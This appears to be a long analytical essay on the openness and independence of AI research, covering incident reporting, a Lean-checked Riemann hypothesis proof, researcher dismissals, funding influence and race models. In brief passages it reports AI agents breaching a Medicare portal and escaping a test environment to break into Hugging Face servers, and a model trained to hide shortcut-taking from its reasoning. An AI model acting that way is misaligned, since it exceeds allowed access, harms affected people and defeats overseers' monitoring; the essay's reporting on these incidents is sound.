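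These reports are useful to others who run agents, but OpenAI decides what counts as an incident and when to publish it. Outsiders don't know how many tasks the agents carried out in the same months, so they can't convert the total of 19 into a rate. They also can't compare it with another company's total unless both companies define an incident the same way. As with university laboratories, the organisation that reports incidents most carefully may look the most dangerous.

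The delay can also do harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government that doesn't know about a breach can't fix the vulnerability, look for copies of the data or warn patients. The delay seems to have mattered little this time, but the government couldn't assess the effects for itself for three months.

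Google's account of a training mistake, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), is a better example of disclosure. During one training run, Google accidentally penalised a model for writing in its reasoning about shortcuts, meaning ways of completing a task without doing it properly. The penalty trained the model to mention shortcuts less often. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, which looked like progress, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

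No law required Google to publish this, and a rival could easily have made the same mistake and celebrated the 61%. Because Google included the numbers, other companies know what to look for in their own training runs. Google did benefit from publishing, since the episode supports its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and most scientists would also rather publish a mistake that supports their position.

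### Openness in universities

Academic AI research has become better documented over the same period. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a checklist of the details needed to repeat an experiment and encouraged authors to submit their code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three-quarters in a year. The checklist also improves the papers that companies submit, but it doesn't require them to submit any.

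AI may also make academics more secretive. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, worries that mathematicians will stop sharing open problems. In the past, someone who posed a good problem could expect help with it and some of the credit. Now a stranger with a powerful model might solve it first, which would be a disaster for a graduate student who had planned to spend three years on it. AI companies would have the best chance of solving such problems first, since they can use models that nobody else has.

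## Who can check what AI companies report?

To check a claim, a scientist needs access to the thing it describes, independence from whoever made the claim, and enough time to finish while the answer still matters. The owner of a closed AI model controls access to it and can influence who studies it and how long they have.

### A proof that anyone can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that develop Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

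Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or why. The communities still had four things to establish:

- **The statement is right.** The hypothesis was already in the library, where experts in number theory had vetted the wording.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
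- **The code proves that statement and not a similar one.** Two independent programs compared the statements and found that they matched.
- **The logic is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the wording of the statement depends on human judgement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had also posted the four questions eight days before the release, so nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof.

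*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks that a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran on the day of release. One of them used an independently written program and took about 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a second set of checks on the University of Waterloo's computers, with scripts that anyone can use to repeat them. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, but anyone who thinks this makes the checks less independent can run the same checkers without Claude.

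Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was correct before they understood it. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge released no readable paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a work in progress, still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove.

The Lean code also can't show how much of the work Claude did. Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. Anyone can check the theorem, but outsiders have to rely on Alpöge and Anthropic's account of how they found it.

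### Why a safety claim is harder to check

A company might say that its model won't help a user build a weapon. Anyone with an account can disprove this by getting the model to help once, but failed attempts don't prove the claim.

If a model fails on a proportion *p* of requests, it has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A researcher who runs 3,000 such tests without a failure can therefore be 95% confident only that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 requests. It could still fail about a million times in a billion similar requests.

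The same arithmetic applies to the company, but it can run far more tests. It can also test a version without safeguards, examine the model's internal workings, and compare the tests with what its customers ask. An outsider can do these things only with the company's permission, which some external evaluators get by contract.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and tracking where knowledge comes from. This is a sensible division of labour, but the paper points out that closed models make that work harder too.

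### The enzyme dispute

Some claims can be partly checked. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026).

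Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to the Irish Times article *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Mestre could dispute who made the discovery first because his team had done its own work on the same system. But no one outside Anthropic could see what instructions the agents had received, how many searches had failed, or how much people had selected from the results. He didn't accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

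The match between the two findings is weak evidence of copying, since scientists often make the same discovery independently. Anthropic's denial is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it. A full log of the agents' instructions and actions would settle most of the argument about human guidance. Someone independent would also have to examine Claude's training data to rule out any influence from the Copenhagen conversations.

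The dispute arose only because another team happened to have the same result. Otherwise, few people would have had grounds to question how independently Claude had worked.

### Terms of service

Most leading models are available to paying customers, but the terms of service often forbid useful tests. Companies commonly prohibit users from bypassing a model's safeguards or trying to work out how it was built. Testing whether the safeguards work requires trying to bypass them, so testers may lose their accounts. The image-generation company Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film concept artist, after he showed that its model could produce close copies of frames from well-known films.

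Social media companies have also threatened researchers with large bills and lawsuits. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) recounts that X, formerly Twitter, told some academics to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used automatically collected posts to report a rise in hate speech. A federal judge dismissed that case in 2024, but a small research group may not be able to afford its legal defense, even in a case it would win.

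These disputes were about copying data, so they are an imperfect guide to how AI companies would treat someone who tested a model. Nobody can count the tests that people decided not to run, either.

In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies offer good-faith researchers a "safe harbour". It had two parts:

- **Legal:** the company would promise not to sue researchers who followed accepted rules for reporting flaws.
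- **Technical:** the company would not suspend their accounts for doing the research.

An attacker could pose as a researcher to get this protection, and the two may type exactly the same things. The group suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could let suspended users appeal. Researchers would still have to responsibly report what they found, so the promise wouldn't protect someone who used a flaw to do harm.

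Software security offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for bias or bad medical advice, which aren't security flaws in the usual sense.

Some companies give selected researchers free or deeper access, but this lets a company choose its own examiners. Meta did something similar when it studied the 2020 US election with academics. It approved all the experimental designs, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". A safe harbour would help people no company had selected, but it would protect only the tests they could already run and wouldn't give them model weights or internal records.

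### Academic tests of outdated models

Checking also takes time, and academics often test models that better ones have already overtaken. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this delay in *Frontier Lag*. They used a language model to identify and read 18,574 papers that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. Nearly all were published between January 2022 and April 2026. For 12,668 of these papers, they could compare the best model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

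They compared the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Two models may have taken different tests, so an average of their scores would be misleading. Epoch AI instead estimates an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores in this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

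A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The number *α* sets how quickly scores rise with ability on that benchmark. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful, such as the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5.

The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best available. That is about ten months of progress at the rate the leading models were improving. The gap grew by about four points with each year of publication.

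However, the size of the gap depends on when the researchers ran their tests, and most didn't say. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could search for a date, only 18.4% gave one. For the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, and then tried other assumptions:

| When the test took place | Papers | Median gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 12,671 | 14.84 |
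| 180 days before | 12,668 | 10.45 |
| 365 days before | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| On the date the paper gave | 746 | 3.52 |

An earlier test date makes the gap smaller because the best available model was weaker then. The papers that gave a date are the most reliable evidence, but there are few of them, and their authors may have been more careful in other ways. The median gap at the time of testing seems to be between three and ten months of progress. The gap is larger by the time people read a paper, because newer models come out while it is waiting for publication.

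Many researchers also didn't say which version of ChatGPT they had tested. Gringras and Salahshoor treated the unnamed versions as GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, even in papers published in 2025. When they guessed the version from the paper's date instead, the median gap fell only to 9.01 points.

The study didn't test why academics use older models. Cost, access and slow publishing could all contribute. Access can't be the whole explanation, since every model in the comparison was available to the public and 17% of the papers tested the best one. Academics also don't seem to be choosing weak models to make AI look bad, because papers with negative conclusions were no further behind than papers with positive ones.

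The delay can still mislead readers. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the particular models tested. A doctor or official who reads that AI can't do something may be reading about a model that better ones replaced long ago. These papers mostly tested how well models did practical work, so they don't show how far behind academic safety tests are. But a safety test of an old model has the same weakness, because the company can reply that it has fixed the problem, and outsiders must then start again.

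Academics also leave out details, often through carelessness. Switching a model's reasoning on or off can change the results greatly, but only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models stated which setting the researchers used.

### Does company money influence research or bias it?

Company money can make some research more prominent without making any of it wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how a company can change the balance of evidence in a field just by funding researchers whose methods already tend to favour it, without asking anyone to alter a result.

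Suppose 100 researchers study a product, and each publishes one paper a year. Half use a method that tends to detect harm, and half use one that tends to miss it. A company then funds 20 of the researchers who use the second method, which lets them publish two papers a year each. The field now produces 70 reassuring papers and 50 worrying ones a year, although no one has changed methods.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that this kind of influence is already widespread in research on technology. They do not measure an effect, and most of their examples come from social media.

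The choice of standard for statistical significance can decide a result. Meta researchers used a lenient standard in a 2010 study of benefits to well-being, while the later research on the 2020 election used a stricter one that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. In the election research, people who stopped using Meta's platform appeared to vote for Donald Trump 2.6% less, a result that failed the strict standard but would have passed the lenient one. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, though, and the two papers were 14 years apart, so the difference doesn't show that Meta chose each standard to suit itself.

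Their evidence on undeclared funding is also suggestive rather than conclusive. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received its grants or fellowships, while a search of a large catalogue found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged money from the company. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a number of people and the other a number of papers. Some recipients may have published nothing from the funding, and the catalogue may miss some acknowledgements.

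For AI, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, provide better numbers. They and their colleagues used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, published between 2018 and 2022, to find out who had paid for the work:

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
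| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Other researchers clearly pay attention to company-funded papers. That is evidence of influence, but the funding may not be the cause. Companies may choose to fund stronger researchers, and many papers that introduce widely used software or models come from companies.

Gnewuch and Ruas's figures give less support to their claim that company-funded research is increasingly insular. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average across all the groups, but publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own groups even more. Researchers seem to cite people in similar circumstances, whoever funds them.

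To find bias, researchers would have to compare industry-funded and independent studies of the same question, as Cochrane did for drug trials. Citation counts can't show bias, because misleading papers can also be widely cited.

Companies also support research with credits, which pay for computing or for access to their models. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examines whether credits affect which models scientists choose, using 104,226 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in many fields. Papers that acknowledged credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to involve an open-weight model than otherwise similar papers. About four in five papers with no identified funding involved an open-weight model.

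Other scientists can keep a copy of an open-weight model and repeat the work years later, but they can repeat work on a closed model only while the company still offers it.

The difference associated with credits looks small, however, and credits may not have caused it. Scientists who received credits also used larger models, and once Trišović and Sivaloganathan took size into account, the difference fell to 1.9 points. Among papers with complete information on the authors' countries, it was 1.1 points and no longer statistically significant. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits. Scientists may also have chosen a model before seeking credits, since someone who already wanted to use GPT would apply to OpenAI.

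Even if credits do steer scientists towards closed models, that would only show that credits influence which tools they use, not that their conclusions are biased. Trišović and Sivaloganathan disclose that they received Microsoft funding and OpenAI credits. Their findings aren't especially favourable to either company, so their study is a small counterexample to the idea that sponsored researchers only produce results their sponsors like.

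### How good is ordinary peer review?

Companies can reasonably reply to these worries that they have the data and computing power many studies need. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that working with a company can give academics data they couldn't otherwise get, but academics then depend on the company to supply it correctly. In one project, researchers waited almost two years for data from Facebook. After they had written several papers, the data turned out to omit nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Nothing suggests that Facebook did this on purpose, but the researchers had no other source to compare the data with.

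Company researchers also review papers for the same conferences as academics, and they often know more about large models than anyone in a university. Their expertise improves reviews of submitted work but, like the NeurIPS checklist, it can't make a company submit a safety test.

Academic peer review also misses a lot. In an experiment published in 2008, researchers planted nine serious errors in each of several papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found about three of the nine on average. In 2014 NeurIPS sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them. A company's internal review could easily be as thorough.

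Publication gives other people a chance to find what reviewers missed. Around the time Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written in the ordinary way. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Because they had the whole argument, they could check it without an invitation from the author or a contract with his employer.

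## How free are company researchers to choose topics, publish and speak?

A researcher at a company usually needs the employer's permission to publish, and may need it to change topic or discuss the work in public. University researchers have more freedom to do all three, although they depend on grants. A company can allow one freedom while restricting another. For example, Anthropic employees have publicly said that AI might kill everyone, but Anthropic keeps its training methods secret.

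### Choosing topics

A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for a serious reason, such as misconduct or a financial crisis, so tenured professors can take up unpopular subjects without risking their jobs. Most academics don't have this protection. The American Association of University Professors found that about 24% of American faculty held full-time tenured posts in 2021. Doctoral students mostly work on their supervisors' topics.

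A company can close a research team whenever its plans change, and OpenAI has closed several. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team never received its 20%.

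OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its other research groups, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do on safety. Safety researchers may well have more influence on a product when they work beside the people building it, but a separate team has a leader who can complain when promised resources don't arrive. After OpenAI split up the team, outsiders had no way to tell how much computing power the researchers' work received.

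OpenAI disbanded the much smaller Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Its six or seven members had explained the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation, moved the members to other teams and made their leader, Josh Achiam, its "chief futurist". Despite its name, the team wasn't a technical alignment group, so its closure is weak evidence about how much alignment research OpenAI does.

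Even a fraction of the computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team would have been far more than most universities could offer. Some researchers will therefore reasonably choose to work at a company on projects that a university couldn't have started, even though the company might end them.

### The Gebru dispute

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models with colleagues from Google and the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that these models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudice from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and write so fluently that readers may think the models understand what they are saying. Google was already using the technology in its search engine.

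Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru says the company fired her, while Google says she resigned (Fortune, 2020).

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru's team had allowed one day for internal review when the company required two weeks. Her colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice.

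Dean's scientific criticism may have been fair, but if an academic reviewer had made it, the researchers could have replied or tried another journal. At Google, the reviewers worked for a company with a commercial interest in the subject, and Gebru couldn't publish over their objections without leaving. The University of Washington didn't stop its researchers from publishing. The paper passed peer review at a conference and came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it.

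Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author, publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network, and dismissed her a month later. The company said an account had been used to copy thousands of files and share them with outsiders, according to Fortune (2021).

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", including face analysis, political affiliation and systems that recommend content. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. In at least three cases, Google asked them not to show its technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. In February 2021, Google promised its researchers it would improve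 the review process.

### Meta's research on its users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers the best-documented examples of a technology company studying harm to its own users. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to journalists and the American authorities. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It also said that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, girls who were struggling were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt.

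According to court filings made public in November 2025 in a lawsuit by American school districts, Meta and the survey company Nielsen ran a study called Project Mercury in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and didn't publish the results.

Meta says the study's method was flawed. That is plausible because people know when they have stopped using Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But at least one Meta researcher believed the study showed a real effect on how much people compared themselves with others. If Meta had published the study, outside scientists could have judged the flaw and designed a better experiment.

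In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate committee that the company had suppressed research on risks to children in virtual reality. They and other current and former employees said that lawyers had screened, edited or blocked the work. Meta called this a false narrative built from selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. That total shows that Meta allowed some such research, but it doesn't show how many studies Meta refused or what it removed from those it approved.

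These cases give other companies an incentive not to investigate harm, because investigating creates documents that someone may later leak or use in court.

### OpenAI's economists

In 2023 OpenAI researchers co-wrote a widely read paper estimating that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. By 2025 the company had become more reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, according to four people who spoke to *Wired* that December. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left in September, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the research team was under pressure to advocate for the company.

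OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should "build solutions" to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was itself releasing AI. A spokesperson said the economists did rigorous work, including research on where AI might cause disruption.

Unlike in Gebru's case, the public knows of no finished paper that the company blocked. The reports are evidence of pressure on the economists, and the departures make the reports more credible, but outsiders can't tell what findings, if any, are missing.

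### How contracts and shares discourage criticism

A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and based only on public facts. A former employee who had signed only the first could say that the company takes too many risks, but couldn't quote an internal test as evidence. One who had signed both couldn't safely do either, except where whistleblower laws override the contract.

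AI companies have good reasons for non-disclosure agreements, since an employee could otherwise take a valuable training method to a rival. A ban on criticism is harder to justify because it protects a company's reputation rather than its secrets.

Shares can discourage criticism even without such a clause. Companies often pay researchers partly in shares that vest (become theirs) in instalments over about four years. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. After 18 months, $1.5 million has vested, and losing the job would cost the researcher the other $2.5 million. If the company isn't yet publicly traded, the researcher may also need its permission to sell the vested shares.

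OpenAI went further by threatening to take away departing employees' vested shares. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that employees who left had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing those shares. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, refused to sign, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth.

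Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. He may have signed them without reading every clause, so what he knew remains in dispute. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements and promised not to cancel vested shares.

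Anthropic, like OpenAI, restricted criticism. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it wouldn't enforce them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

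- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI agreed that debate was important and pointed out that it had an anonymous hotline. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed and could reveal a trade secret by mistake. But without it, a company could ignore a warning indefinitely and still punish anyone who made it public.

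### The resignations of 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. The most prominent resignation came in September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and was especially worried about AI that could improve itself, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026).

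Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also acknowledged that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Few industries have senior employees who talk like this about their employer's product. But Anthropic itself warns that AI is dangerous, so a general warning tests its tolerance less than publishing an embarrassing internal result would.

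By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. In July the company had revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

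The three give these accounts of what happened:

| | Why OpenAI dismissed them, by their own account | Their defence |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and policies were still changing during the investigation |
| Wang | Her access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove it |
| Balesni | Putting safety before the company's near-term interests | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

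Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason orally, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang opened a sensitive email but says she did so by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to a news site that had reported concerns about how well people could monitor OpenAI's latest model.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the safety researchers it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't disclose the details. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

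Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that it cited their handling of information. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether their safety work contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details of a personnel investigation. But a company could enforce a real rule more strictly against researchers it found inconvenient, and outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the rules and how OpenAI treated similar cases. Google's explanation for locking out Mitchell in 2021 was just as hard to check.

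The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight committees on October 8. Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the researchers worried the dismissals would have a "chilling" effect on other employees. This could happen even if OpenAI was right about all three, because colleagues who don't know exactly what is allowed will probably avoid anything that might not be. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company to write clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

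They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. So far it hasn't. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR as one of four organisations that would work inside the company as assessors.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Many Google DeepMind employees had signed a non-disparagement clause that still applied after they left. In November 2026, some of them asked the company to remove it. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens had joined an internal discussion of the clause.

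Google said that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and didn't plan to enforce the clause against former employees. It had begun to leave the clause out of new contracts but hadn't changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee argued that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its only purpose was to intimidate people.

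Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had already tested the clause when she resigned from DeepMind in October over Google's military contracts and criticised the company in public. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori had been prepared to lose her job but found the prospect of a lawsuit from Google more frightening. A Google executive then told British staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it.

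The promise is a real concession, but weaker than deleting the clause, because later managers could reverse it and it doesn't cover current employees. The duty to keep confidential information secret would also remain.

### How much power do researchers have?

Top AI researchers are so scarce that they can put unusual pressure on their employers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies let them argue about AI quite freely on social media. More than 1,000 people at AI companies signed the 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier". Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394, or about one in 11 of its roughly 4,500 employees.

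OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its policies depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology. Curi notes that executives were also responding to safety incidents and a political backlash, so the researchers probably deserve only part of the credit.

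Researchers had less success against military work at Google. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing a deal with the Pentagon, but the company signed the deal in April 2026. DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union then voted on a campaign for union recognition, and 98% backed it, according to Fortune (2026). Only union members voted, so the result doesn't show what most DeepMind staff thought.

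Google gave way on a clause that may have been unenforceable anyway, but not on a government contract. Staff pressure seems to work best where a company loses little by conceding or already has another reason to change course. It also probably protects famous researchers better than junior ones, who are easier to replace.

### University researchers depend on funders

Academics can also lose support for unwelcome work. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation, a major funder of computer science, said it would stop funding misinformation research that others could use to restrict free speech. Over the following weeks it cancelled more than 1,000 grants, many of them on misinformation or diversity. The cuts affected misinformation research, which AI companies had largely left to universities.

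Many academics also take money from the companies they might criticise. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science professors at four leading universities. Of those whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't show whether the funding affected their conclusions.

Joan Donovan, who studied misinformation at Harvard, accused the university in 2023 of closing her project to please donors with links to Meta. Harvard denied it, saying its rules required a faculty member to lead such projects and that Donovan wasn't one. As at OpenAI, the researcher suspected a motive other than the ordinary rule the employer cited.

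A professor can look for another funder and publish without the previous funder's permission, but a company researcher who changes employers usually has to leave the data and unpublished results behind.

### Should safety-minded researchers leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8, 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. In a letter published the same day, Korbak and two other researchers, whom OpenAI had just dismissed, instead urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission.

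In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained why this choice is difficult. The people who care most about an organisation's faults are often the first to leave, which removes its best internal critics. But managers have more reason to listen to critics who could leave. Researchers therefore have little bargaining power if they would never resign, and none inside the company once they have.

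Two people who left DeepMind had tried to change it first. Alex Turner sent a proposal on military work to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Nobody acted on it before Google signed the Pentagon deal, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Liguori, who worked on using AI to save energy, still sees value in fighting from inside, but Breese reports that she came to describe her work as "building the nice face of the devil". On that view, well-meaning employees can make a company look more responsible without making it behave better.

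The effect of leaving also depends on the job. A company loses someone who made its models more capable when a person like Coxon leaves a pretraining team, but an alignment researcher's departure removes someone who was trying to make the models safer, and the company may hire a less cautious replacement. Leike avoided part of this problem by moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, where he continued his alignment research, but his move also strengthened a competitor.

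A resignation can get public attention that years of internal argument don't. After Coxon left, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. But former employees can't see the next model, and what they know goes out of date within months. The case for staying is therefore strongest for people who can see dangerous results, have the authority to act on them, and are willing to resign if the company ignores them. Safety researchers with neither access nor influence would probably do more good outside, if they could find a job with enough computing power to continue their work.

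## How do competition and investors change the risks AI companies accept?

Even a company full of cautious researchers has to think about its rivals. If it delays a model to run more tests, a less careful company may release one first, and the delay may not make anyone safer.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of how careful the losers were.

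A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

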